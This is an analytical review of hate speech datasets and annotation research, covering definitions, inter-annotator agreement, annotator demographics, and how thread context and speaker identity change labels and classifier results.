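*Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022) combines legal precedent with earlier labelling schemes, psychology and sociology to define "hate-based rhetoric". At least three annotators labelled each of 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The main labels are "assault on human dignity", "call for violence" and "not hateful", and a post can receive both of the first two. Annotators also recorded which kind of group a post targeted, whether the hate was explicit and whether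 the language was vulgar.

The legal sources in the paper's bibliography include the German Criminal Code and two US Supreme Court cases, *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* and *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire*, the 1942 decision on fighting words. The German influence is easier to see, because the label "assault on human dignity" closely resembles the dignity offence in section 130 of the code. The American cases could hardly have supplied a definition, since neither lets a government punish hate speech as such. Neither "assault on human dignity" nor "call for violence" is a legal category. "Call for violence" is the closest label to incitement, but the text of a post can't establish the other elements of incitement.

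The agreement figures that Bäumler and colleagues list for this corpus can be used to estimate how common each label was. For "assault on human dignity", kappa is 0.23 and PABAK, a second measure of agreement, is 0.67. PABAK assumes that chance agreement is always one half, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus one, which means the annotators agreed 83.5% of the time. At that level of agreement, a kappa of 0.23 implies chance agreement of about 0.79. That happens when annotators use a label about 12% of the time, because 0.12² + 0.88² ≈ 0.79. The same calculation for "call for violence" gives about 1%.

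On Gab, annotators marked attacks on dignity roughly twelve times as often as calls for violence. Although Davidson and colleagues studied Twitter, the ratio supports their claim that a definition limited to violence would leave out most of what people call hate speech.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, by a different Kennedy and colleagues (2020), uses the list of groups in US hate crime law but drops the requirement that a crime was committed. As Khurana and colleagues quote them, they included powerful groups as well as groups that have suffered discrimination. They acknowledged that US law defines incitement narrowly, but they deliberately took a broader view of how speech leads to violence.

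Each of the corpus's 39,565 comments has a score on a scale that runs from support for a group, through neutral remarks, to calls for its extermination. The 26.2% of comments that score above a cut-off count as hate speech. A scale is better than a single label because a developer who cares mostly about violent posts can raise the cut-off. But a high score doesn't mean that a comment is illegal. "All of Group A should be wiped out" belongs at the top of the scale, and it is usually protected speech in the US unless it is likely to produce imminent violence.

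| Dataset | How the creators chose the posts | Labels | Share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and Hirschberg | Web paragraphs with words about Judaism or Israel | Antisemitic, and six other kinds of hate | About 9% (antisemitic) |
| Waseem and Hovy | Tweets with slurs and contentious terms | Racist, sexist, neither | 32% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Tweets with Hatebase terms | Hate speech, offensive, neither | 5% |
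| Founta and colleagues | Mostly random tweets, plus some likely to be abusive | Abusive, hateful, normal, spam | 7.5% of judgments |
| Gab Hate Corpus | Random Gab posts | Assault on dignity, call for violence, not hateful | Roughly 12% and 1% of judgments (estimated) |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Comments selected partly by a model's scores | A score with a cut-off | 26.2% |

The last column is a poor measure of how strict each definition is. Waseem and Hovy's 32% is high partly because they searched for topics that attract abuse. Founta and colleagues drew about 70,000 tweets at random and added 10,000 with a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word. If they had added 30,000 such tweets, the hateful share would have gone up under the same definition.

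### One word, several meanings

Datasets can use the same label in opposite ways. In Davidson and colleagues' dataset, "offensive" means that a tweet is not hate speech. Waseem and Hovy apply the word to hateful tweets, introducing their eleven tests for hate speech with "A tweet is offensive if it". Warner and Hirschberg's definition describes hate speech as "abusive", but Founta and colleagues use "abusive" as the alternative to "hateful". Merging these datasets by label name would teach a classifier contradictory rules.

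Fortuna, Soler and Wanner systematically compared datasets in *Toxic, hateful, offensive or abusive?* (2020). According to Khurana and colleagues, the study found that even datasets with very generic categories can produce classifiers that perform differently, because the definitions diverge or the annotation is inconsistent.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a surprising label is an annotator's mistake or follows from the dataset's definition of hate speech. *HateXScore* (2026), which proposes a way to grade models' explanations, discusses the post "hate white people" from the Latent Hatred dataset. The post is labeled "non-hateful", which the paper calls a likely oversight by the annotators. That may well be right, but the same label would be correct in the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset (DGHS), whose guidelines put white people out of scope.

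### Do classifiers follow their dataset's definition?

A developer who picks a dataset for its definition of hate speech assumes that a classifier trained on the data will apply that definition. Khurana and colleagues tested this assumption on six datasets: Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, Founta, Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain and DGHS.

They first compared each published definition with four of their five earlier criteria, leaving out the speaker because the datasets don't identify speakers. For each part of a criterion, such as insults or incitement to violence, they noted whether the definition included it, excluded it or didn't mention it.

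They then trained two fairly small language models, fBERT and RoBERTa, on each dataset and tested them on HateCheck, a set of simple, clear-cut posts. They adjusted HateCheck's labels to match each dataset's definition and added posts about men and white people, as well as offensive posts with no link to any group. They expected accuracy of about 80% or more on anything a definition covers, because the test posts are so easy. When a model fell short, they searched its training data for related words to find out why.

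Most of the models fell short on several parts of their definitions. Those trained on Davidson and colleagues' data were good at recognising posts that incite violence but only average on posts that incite hatred or insult a group, even though Davidson and colleagues had chosen a broad definition precisely to include such posts. Results improved when Khurana and colleagues removed the tweets labelled "offensive" from the training data, so part of the problem was the boundary between "offensive" and "hate speech".

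The Waseem and Hovy models failed for a different reason. They often labelled racism as sexism, even though racism is central to the definition. The word "black" appears in only 64 of the training tweets, and only 11 of those are labelled "racist". That may be because, as the original paper reports, all 1,972 racist tweets came from just nine users, and the most common words in them were about Islam. The eleven tests cover racism against any minority, but the models were trained mostly on one kind.

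DGHS came closest to its definition. Annotators with detailed guidelines built it by writing posts to fool a classifier. Even so, models trained on it labelled attacks on white people as hateful, although the guidelines don't count them as hate speech. Many training posts that contain the word "white" promote white supremacy and are correctly labelled as hate, so the models had probably learned to associate the word with hate.

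The study is good evidence that a published definition doesn't guarantee how a classifier will behave, but less reliable as a ranking of datasets. Some of the definitions are only a sentence or two long, and Khurana and colleagues had to guess what they were meant to include. DGHS may have had an advantage, because some of its creators also worked on HateCheck. The study didn't cover large language models, which can be given a definition directly.

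### Testing on someone else's data

A classifier that has learned what hate speech is should also work on posts from another dataset. Khurana and colleagues tested models trained on each dataset on the hateful posts in the others. Models trained on DGHS caught about 90% of the hateful posts in Davidson and colleagues' data and 95% of those in HateXplain. Models trained on the other datasets did much worse.

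Surprisingly, models trained on one dataset did no better on a dataset with a similar definition than on one with a different definition. This is weak evidence that definitions don't matter, because the test measured only the share of hateful posts that a model caught and ignored false alarms. A program that flagged everything would score 100%. More than half of the posts in DGHS are hateful, so models trained on it may simply flag posts more readily. When Khurana and colleagues made hateful posts rarer in the DGHS training data, the models' results on other datasets dropped significantly. Cutting the number of training posts had no such effect.

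Earlier studies they review also found that the choice of training posts affects how well models perform. Swamy and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on balanced datasets do better on other datasets, and Yoder and colleagues (2022) found that models are poor at detecting hatred of groups they weren't trained on.

A classifier can apply its own definition of hate speech perfectly and still score poorly on a test set labelled under a different one. For example, if its definition covers only attacks on groups, it may be tested on 100 posts labelled as hateful under a codebook that also counts insults to individuals. If 30 of the posts are such insults, the classifier catches only the other 70, so its recall is 70%. More training data labelled under the narrower definition wouldn't raise that figure.

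To find out how much of a drop comes from the definition, the choice of posts or the annotators, researchers would have to change one and keep the other two the same. Warner and Hirschberg's correction comes close to doing this for annotators, and the rebalancing of DGHS does it for the mix of posts. Testing a model on somebody else's dataset usually changes all three. The annotators are especially hard to account for because 78 of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey come with no information about who labeled them, so a reader can't tell whether the annotators knew the slang or dialect they were judging.

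*Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a system that detects and explains hate speech in English, French and Greek. The researchers wanted to test it on existing datasets, but the French one contained many aggressive posts that weren't hate speech under their definition, and many tweets in the English one were labelled harmless even though they clearly demeaned people for their identity. The researchers couldn't tell whether these were errors or different interpretations of hate speech, so they set the old labels aside and had people experienced with the subject relabel the posts.

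## Whether written definitions make annotators agree

Relabelling posts under a new definition helps only if annotators apply it the same way. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving groups of people different instructions for the same posts and measuring how much the members of each group agree with one another.

### A short definition

For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected 541 German tweets about the European refugee crisis by searching for hashtags that people can use as insults. They first labelled the tweets themselves, two people to a tweet. Although they all knew the published definitions, their agreement was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

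Fifty-six people then answered a survey about 20 tweets, in one of two versions assigned at random. Twenty-five of them saw Twitter's rule above every tweet. The rule banned promoting violence against people, or directly attacking or threatening them, on the basis of race, religion and several other characteristics. The other 31 saw no definition. Everyone answered three questions about each tweet: whether it was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

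Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 if some uncertainty is tolerable. The study had so few people and tweets that it could have missed a modest improvement, but not one large enough to make the labels reliable.

People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, while people who didn't see it wanted to ban 17.6%. The share they called hate speech was 32.6% with the definition and 40.3% without, a difference that could easily be chance. People who saw the definition answered the "hate speech" and "ban" questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues infer that these participants partly adopted the definition as their own opinion. A simpler explanation is that Twitter's rule lists things users may not do, so anyone who thinks a tweet breaks it has more or less decided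 that Twitter should ban it. Either way, each person's answers to the two questions became more consistent, but people didn't agree more with each other.

### Full guidelines

Röttger and colleagues tested their distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation on 60 crowdworkers in the UK, randomly assigned to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. The researchers picked tweets on which the original annotators had split two to one.

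| Group | Question | Help with the answer | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One sentence: the post is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Full guidelines | The same question as the short-definition group | A link to detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

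People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Those given the definition had probably relied on their own opinions anyway. The results of the two experiments are therefore consistent for short definitions. The high figure comes from a kind of instruction that Ross and colleagues didn't test.

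A one-sentence definition isn't enough because it leaves each annotator to decide whether a statement like P1 ("Group A people live off our money") is "abusive". Ross and colleagues mention a similar claim, that refugees "will live off our money". They call it generalising and maybe unfair, but can't tell whether it is hate speech. Guidelines can settle the matter by stating whether accusing a group of living at others' expense counts, so that the annotator only has to recognise the accusation. Twitter's rule also didn't list refugees, so participants had to work out whether an attack on refugees was really an attack on a nationality or a religion.

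Neither study describes training its annotators, so training doesn't explain the difference between them. The choice of posts may explain part of it. Tweets that had already divided annotators ought to be difficult, which makes a kappa of 0.78 more impressive, but the difficulty may have been of a kind that a rule can fix. The original task made annotators choose between "hate speech" and "offensive". *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), an experiment on how to lay out the labelling task, describes that choice as too restrictive and too hard. Asking whether a tweet targets a protected group would settle many of those cases. It would settle fewer of the German tweets, which were mostly about refugees or Islam, so annotators had to judge how severe the attack was. The choice of posts can't explain the gap between Röttger and colleagues' own groups, though, because all three saw the same tweets.

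That leaves the guidelines themselves, which were both longer and more precise than the single sentence. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, separated a definition's content from its length, although they studied bias in news articles, not hate speech. For each type of bias, they gave each of 354 people one of six definitions: a short or long version of one of three ideas of what the bias consists of. For bias in language, people looking for slanted word choice rated articles 3.77 on average on a six-point scale, while people looking for demeaning labels rated the same set 2.97. Length had little effect on the ratings, and alpha was 0.40 with the long versions and 0.35 with the short ones. The long versions only explained and illustrated the same idea, and extra words probably don't help much unless they settle cases that the short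 version leaves open.

A platform should also expect a kappa below 0.78 in practice. The closest thing to a large-scale check is the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues, which found a kappa of 0.50 across 1.6 million labels. The comparison is rough, because their samples covered eight languages and contained far fewer hateful tweets, which tends to lower kappa. Annotators agreed most on the more extreme kinds of hate speech.

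Even with a fixed rule, the wording of the question affects the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented an online forum policy that banned comments with any of three features. They asked one group of people whether each feature was present, and another whether the comment broke the policy. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the first produced more violations. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for comments, and much larger for school meals and pets, which they also tested. A developer who asks annotators "does this post dehumanise a group?" and treats every yes as a violation will therefore flag somewhat more posts than people applying the rule directly.

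Röttger and colleagues don't recommend full guidelines for descriptive annotation, where a kappa of 0.20 doesn't indicate bad work. But a dataset can only serve as a survey of opinion if dozens or even hundreds of people from the relevant population judge each post, and most datasets have three to five annotators per post. The researchers also placed 11 datasets on a scale from descriptive to prescriptive. The Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, whose classifiers came closest to following their definition, is among the most prescriptive. The datasets from Davidson and colleagues and from Waseem and Hovy fit neither approach, because their instructions include criteria that depend on opinion, such as whether a hashtag is "problematic".

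### Who the annotators are

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement among annotators, which are mistakes in doing the task, ambiguous policies and real differences in values. Better training reduces mistakes and clearer wording reduces ambiguity, but neither settles whose values a developer should adopt. The paper's example of ambiguity is a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether quoting such language to educate people is allowed. P5, in which a member of Group A reports being called vermin, raises a similar problem. The researchers admit that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. For instance, clarifying a rule that an AI system's outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood"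 requires deciding whose understanding of those values counts.

If values matter, labels should depend on who gives them. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed the judgements of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 social media comments. On the same comments, women wanted removal slightly more often than men (33% against 30%), and Asian respondents wanted it most often (39%). Even small differences like these can add up. Chen and Lee simulated teams of moderators in which one member's recorded judgement decided whether each comment was removed, then calculated how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. When men's share of the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity perceived by women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black users got the smallest reduction even when the teams matched the US population. Because the respondents were following their own standards,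 detailed guidelines would presumably shrink the effect, but the simulation can't be used to estimate by how much.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) found less evidence that annotators' characteristics affect their judgements. It reanalysed four datasets of harmful language with a model that allows for some annotators being stricter than others. In the two datasets it analysed in full, one of them the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. The wording of the posts mattered more, and its effect sometimes varied between annotators. In the other of these two datasets, for example, hateful words influenced older annotators more than younger ones. By contrast, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of posts that polarise annotators, identifies ethnicity and gender as consistent sources of that polarisation.

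These results can be reconciled, because averages can hide disagreements over individual posts. If women rate one post two points higher than men do and another two points lower, gender makes no difference on average, even though men and women disagree about both posts. Political differences can also change direction. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, Republicans applied the label "hate speech" more than other groups did, while most surveys find that people on the right see less hate. Political differences are difficult to check in existing data because only three of the 135 datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues report annotators' political leanings.

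Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, draw the most sceptical conclusion. They interviewed experts, wrote 39 statements about what makes a post hateful, such as "This post encourages violence", and had 170 people rate two posts, one hateful and one neutral. People of different ages and personalities responded differently, so Sang and Stanton argue that training annotators to agree suppresses meaningful differences and may never fully succeed.

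Their evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. Only 27 of the 170 people were outside the 18–33 age group. The age groups differed only on the strictest statistical test, which compares how much of people's answers the model leaves unexplained. This difference doesn't mean older people find posts more or less violent. Nobody in the study received training, so we can't tell from it what training would do. Röttger and colleagues' third group is direct evidence that guidelines can produce high agreement, at least among people in one country.

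Expertise may also matter. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, cites work by Waseem in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both groups were trained.

### What the public wants removed

Surveys of the public are descriptive annotation on a large scale. In 2019, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed 2,622 Germans and Americans eight invented posts each (*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, 2025). The posts ranged from "Women are just different from men" to calls for killing people. The severity of the message had by far the largest effect on people's judgements, and the poster's identity had almost none. Americans wanted the platform to take no action on 47% of the posts, and Germans on 37%.

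People disagreed even about some violent posts. About 60% found "Women should be punched in the face" very or extremely hateful, and at most 52% wanted it deleted. On a 100-point scale, left-leaning participants rated posts about 6 points more hateful than right-leaning participants did, and women rated them about 3 points higher than men did.

Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, asked 13,475 people in ten countries about a single post, which demanded punishment for its targets and called them "filthy animals". The post is at least as harsh as P2 ("Group A are vermin"). Of all respondents, 72.4% wanted the platform to delete the post or suspend its author. The figure was 82.1% in France, 56.1% in the United States, and 47.9% among Americans who were told that the post attacked someone over gender. Political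 ideology predicted the answers in most countries, and how people ranked free speech against protection from harm predicted them in all ten. In the US, support for removal was about 30 percentage points higher among people who strongly favoured protection than among those who strongly favoured free speech.

Munzert and colleagues conclude that if human judgements are this inconsistent, using them as the standard for automated moderation is problematic. This is a good reason not to train a classifier on people's unguided opinions and treat the result as a policy. It is a weaker argument against automation in general, because their participants had no rule to apply.

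### What agreement leaves open

High agreement is evidence that annotators can apply a rule consistently, but a bad rule can also produce it. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to label a post hateful if it contains the word "vermin" and harmless if it doesn't. Kappa would be close to 1, but the annotators would label P5, whose author is reporting abuse, as hateful and P4, the death threat, as harmless.

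The people who relabelled the French tweets for *Explain the Flag* agreed well with one another (alpha = 0.74), but their labels matched the dataset's original ones poorly. The researchers think the original annotators used a narrower definition. If so, each group could have applied its own definition correctly, and a developer could not use agreement statistics to choose between the definitions.

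A law or policy must at least be applied consistently. If P1 stays up when one moderator reviews it and comes down when another does, its author can't know in advance what the platform allows. Judge Carter had a similar worry about the words "vilify" and "humiliate" in New York's law. A definition that people apply with a kappa of 0.15 hardly separates hate speech from other speech, so there is little point in asking whether it separates them correctly. Some inconsistency is unavoidable, because experts may differ even over criminal law, as Khurana and colleagues point out.

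Consistency is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and Sang and Stanton's concern about lost differences applies best when a platform is writing its rule. The platform can consult people who disagree at that stage, including members of the groups under attack, and then ask its annotators to set their own views aside. Surveys can inform the rule, but they can't settle what a government may prohibit. A platform may remove the "filthy animals" post, as 56% of Americans want, but a legislature may not require its removal, because the post is almost certainly protected speech in the US.

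When a written rule is wrong, annotators who apply it consistently all make the same mistake. Under the "vermin" rule, a platform would delete every post like P5, whereas annotators using their own judgement would keep some. But Röttger and colleagues note that people can read and challenge written guidelines, and it is much easier to correct one bad sentence in a rulebook than thousands of private opinions.

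## How context, speaker and consequences enter annotation

The "vermin" rule misclassifies P5 because it doesn't account for who is speaking and why. Human rights experts have designed fuller tests for speech that could lead to violence. They wrote these tests for courts and for people trying to prevent attacks, but annotators could apply them too if they had the necessary information about each post.

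### Two tests that need more than the text

In 2013 the United Nations published the Rabat Plan of Action, the product of expert workshops that ended in Rabat, Morocco. It advises governments and courts on the treaty duty to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. To decide whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime, a court would consider six factors:

- the social and political context at the time;
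- the speaker's standing with the audience;
- the speaker's intent, for which neither negligence nor recklessness is enough;
- the content and form of the speech, such as how provocative and direct it was;
- its extent, including its reach, how often the speaker repeated it and whether the audience had the means to act on it;
- the likelihood of harm, meaning a "reasonable probability" that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the group.

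The intent requirement is stricter than the US rule for threats, where recklessness is enough. According to *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a summary of the plan, a statement must fulfil all six parts to be a crime. It is hard to see how this works for the first two, context and speaker, because a statement can't "fulfil" a political situation, and an unknown speaker can incite a crowd. These two parts make more sense as evidence about intent and likelihood.

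Susan Benesch, a human rights scholar, uses the term "dangerous speech" for speech that makes its audience more likely to commit or accept violence against another group. Sang and Stanton list the five things she considers, which do not include intent: the speaker, the audience, the speech itself, the social and historical context, and the means of dissemination. If a shopkeeper passes on a false rumour that Group A poisoned a well, the neighbours may attack Group A even though the shopkeeper believed the rumour. The shopkeeper's intent would matter to a prosecutor, but not to someone deciding where to send police that night.

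The following table turns both tests into questions for annotators.

| Factor | Which test uses it | A question an annotator could answer | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Both | Had anyone attacked members of the group in this area in the month before the post? | Date and place of the post, records of local violence |
| Speaker | Both | Does the author hold public office or lead an organisation that this audience follows? | The author's public role |
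| Audience | Both (Rabat puts it under extent) | Could the people who saw the post reach the target? | Size and rough location of the audience |
| Intent | Rabat | Is the author attacking the group, or reporting, quoting or mocking an attack? | The thread, the author's other posts |
| Content and form | Both | Does the post urge anyone to act, and how directly? | The text |
| Extent and means | Both | How many people saw the post, and how often has the author repeated it? | View counts, posting history |
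| Likelihood | Rabat as one factor, Benesch as the overall judgement | How probable is it that this post will contribute to an attack? | Everything above, plus records of what followed similar posts |

An annotator who has just the text can properly answer only one of these seven questions. Some answers also change after annotation, since a post with 30 views on Monday may have three million by Friday.

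Narrow questions are easier for annotators to answer than broad ones. *Prohibiting incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence*, by the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19, divides the extent of an expression into its public nature, its means of dissemination and its magnitude. An annotator with the right data could record each of these without deciding how much "extent" is enough.

### What a thread changes

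The surrounding conversation is the easiest extra information to give annotators, and several teams have tested how seeing it affects annotation. Most of them studied toxicity or abuse, which are broader than hate speech, so their percentages are only a rough guide for hate speech.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment. The other also saw the discussion's title and the comment being replied to. The two groups' labels differed on 13 comments (5.2%). The group that saw the context labeled nine of these toxic and four harmless.

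Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found a larger effect in the opposite direction. They had crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets from Founta and colleagues' dataset with the preceding tweets shown, then had the same pool of workers label the tweets alone about three months later. The workers called 18% of the tweets abusive without the thread and 10% with it. Much of the change involved swearing. The correlation between profanity and an "abusive" label fell from 0.77 without the thread to 0.39 with it, because the thread often showed friends joking.

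Menini and colleagues also found that the longer the thread, the fewer tweets workers considered abusive. Workers who saw the thread considered 12% of tweets abusive when there was one earlier tweet and 6% when there were six or more. For workers who saw no thread, the share also fell, from 20% to 14%. Seeing the thread therefore lowered the share by about 8 percentage points whatever the thread's length.

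*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) reports by far the largest effect of context. Crowdworkers labeled the replies in 6,846 parent-and-reply pairs of Reddit comments as hate, counter-hate (challenging or condemning someone else's hate) or neutral. When the workers could see the parent, 38.3% of the labels changed. For example, the reply "A brick is more effective" looks neutral until you know that the parent recommends hitting a woman in the face with a chair.

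The paper's text describes many hateful comments becoming neutral in context, but its table of results shows neutral comments becoming hateful. Of the replies labelled hate with the parent comment visible, 34% had looked neutral without it. The figure for counter-hate was 55%, which makes sense because a rebuttal is hard to recognise without seeing what it rebuts.

| Study | Posts | Labels that changed | Main direction with context |
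|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 random Wikipedia comments | 5% | More toxic |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets with a thread | About 13% | Less abusive |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit replies found through hate words | 38% | Less neutral |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | 5% | Less toxic |

### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of posts explains much of the difference between the two studies. Yu and colleagues searched for comments containing hate words and collected the parent and replies of each, so their dataset contains many arguments in which the parent matters. Pavlopoulos and colleagues sampled at random. In a larger random sample from the same Wikipedia pages, only 1.5% of comments were toxic even with context, and most comments are harmless whatever they reply to.

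The number of labels also affects how many changes are counted. Yu and colleagues used three, so they counted a change from neutral to counter-hate even though neither is hateful. If a developer needs only "hateful" and "not hateful", about 21% of the labels changed, calculated from the percentages Yu and colleagues published.

The direction probably depends on how people talk on each platform and which posts survive long enough for researchers to collect them. Menini and colleagues could retrieve 55% of the tweets that the original dataset had labelled harmless, but only about 39% of the abusive ones, because some users had deleted their tweets and Twitter had suspended other users. The worst abuse was probably missing, so friends swearing at each other would have made up a higher proportion of the tweets that remained.

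Some of the changes had nothing to do with context. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) re-examined all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed in Menini and colleagues' data. One person assessed them and judged that the thread was needed in 55% of cases, that annotators had made a mistake in one round or the other in 31%, and that the remaining 14% were unclear. By that count, the label depended on the thread for about 7% of all the tweets, which is much closer to the Wikipedia result.

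The measured effect of context on toxicity ratings depends on what counts as a change. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) used 10,000 comments, each already rated by ten people without context, and had five new people rate each one with the parent comment visible. The share of raters who found a comment toxic changed for 33.9% of the comments, but the yes-or-no label changed for only 5.3%.

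Even the 33.9% overstates the effect of context. Suppose 10% of all people would find a comment toxic, with or without its parent. The share who call it toxic will still differ between a random group of ten and a random group of five about 73% of the time. To isolate the effect of context, researchers would need another group of five to rate the comment alone, which would show how many scores change by chance.

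The correct label seems to depend on the thread for roughly one post in twenty in ordinary conversation, and for many more in heated arguments. Platforms most need correct labels in those arguments, so a small average effect is a poor reason to hide the thread from annotators.

Annotators don't always read the context they are shown. Pavlopoulos and colleagues first gave annotators all the earlier comments, which they tended to ignore. The researchers then had to show only the parent comment and ask whether it was more or less toxic than the reply. Yu and colleagues made annotators wait a few seconds before the reply appeared. Xenos and colleagues suggest a less laborious approach, in which a program is trained to predict which posts depend on context and moderators see the parent comment only for those.

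### Whether classifiers gain

If few labels depend on context, adding context can improve a classifier only slightly on average. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving classifiers the parent comment and found no improvement. Xenos and colleagues found that adding the parent comment reduced the errors of Google's Perspective API only on comments where context had changed the human score by at least 0.2. On the Reddit data, where context mattered more, adding it raised the average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) from 0.58 to 0.61.

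Menini and colleagues' best program scored 0.89 on tweets alone and at most 0.77 with context, but each version was tested against its own labels. The labels that annotators gave in context are harder to predict because swearing is a less reliable clue. Researchers often cite the lower score as evidence that context makes classifiers worse, but a fair test would also score the text-only program against the in-context labels. The result does show that a high score on tweets labelled in isolation can overstate how well a program performs.

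Newer work hasn't produced much larger gains from context. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, the best model's average F1 was 82% with the parent comment and 81.6% without it. One of the model's three tasks was to predict whether the reply agreed with the parent comment, so it was probably making poor use of that comment.

How a developer adds context also affects a classifier's performance. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had a language model write background notes on tweets whose hatefulness is mostly implied. When their classifier encoded the tweet and the note separately, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.75. When the language model instead rewrote the tweet to include the background, F1 fell to 0.71.

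*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial gains from the parent tweet's content and none from account details. The study doesn't show whether knowing the author would help people judge a post, because the account details described the recipient of the reply, not its writer, and most of the labels came from Perspective.

Giving a model context can worsen an existing bias. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that language models mistake the word "you" for hostility. Among news comments that people considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so the model's labels made conversations appear to grow more toxic, while human labels showed a slight decline. Showing the model the parent comment steepened the false trend among replies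 from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of reply.

### Who is speaking

The speaker's group membership matters most when a post contains a slur. Khurana and colleagues distinguish a speaker who reclaims a slur to reject the insult, which isn't hate speech, from one who uses it to justify the insult. Annotators therefore can't choose a label from group membership alone. For example, a member of Group A who writes "we really are vermin and should all be deported" is endorsing the insult rather than reclaiming it.

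Annotators can't apply this distinction if their instructions tell them to ignore the speaker. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), a study of recorded speech, annotators were told not to infer speakers' identity. They couldn't decide whether one speaker was using a racial slur as an insult or had reclaimed it. They also had trouble telling real toxicity from quotation or reading aloud, even when the passage was recognisably from the Bible. They agreed unanimously on 66% of the samples at first and reached consensus on nearly all after long discussions. Few platforms could hold such discussions for every post.

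Dialect is a less obvious clue to the speaker, and annotators can react to it without noticing. Maarten Sap and colleagues tested this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), using tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Some crowdworkers saw only the tweet, while others were primed with a note about its likely dialect or the author's likely race. The primed workers were less likely to call the tweets offensive.

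The simplest explanation is that the note helped workers recognise ordinary words in a dialect they didn't speak; a more sceptical one is that it made them reluctant to criticise a Black author. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, and it measured offensiveness rather than hate speech. Either way, workers without the note were judging the tweets by the conventions of another dialect, and classifiers trained on such labels reproduce those judgments. Sang and Stanton cite a 2019 study by Davidson and others in which classifiers trained on popular datasets flagged tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than expected.

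The third thing to consider about a speaker is power, which can be a reason to protect a statement or to restrict it. Politicians need to be able to argue about immigration, religion and crime, and voters need to know what politicians think. Khurana and colleagues note that Dutch law gives extra protection to statements that contribute to political debate, as long as they don't infringe other people's rights. But a politician also has more listeners, and some of them will take an insult as permission to act. The Rabat Plan treats a speaker's standing as a reason for concern and calls on political and religious leaders to avoid messages of intolerance and to speak out against them.

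Both arguments start from the fact that people listen to politicians. They conflict only if a dataset has a single label, because annotators must then apply it either more strictly or more leniently to officeholders. Recording the speaker's office separately is better, since it lets the platform decide how the office affects moderation. A platform could then keep a minister's post up because voters should see it, but still treat it as more dangerous than the same post from a student, for example by not recommending it to anyone.

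### How rarely datasets record intent

Many platform rules depend on intent. Instagram, for instance, may allow hate speech that someone shares to challenge it, but asks users to make that intent clear. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 42 papers that introduced datasets of online abuse. Twenty mentioned intent in their definitions or instructions, 15 gave annotators some context and 14 had annotators identify the target. Only three papers did all of these.

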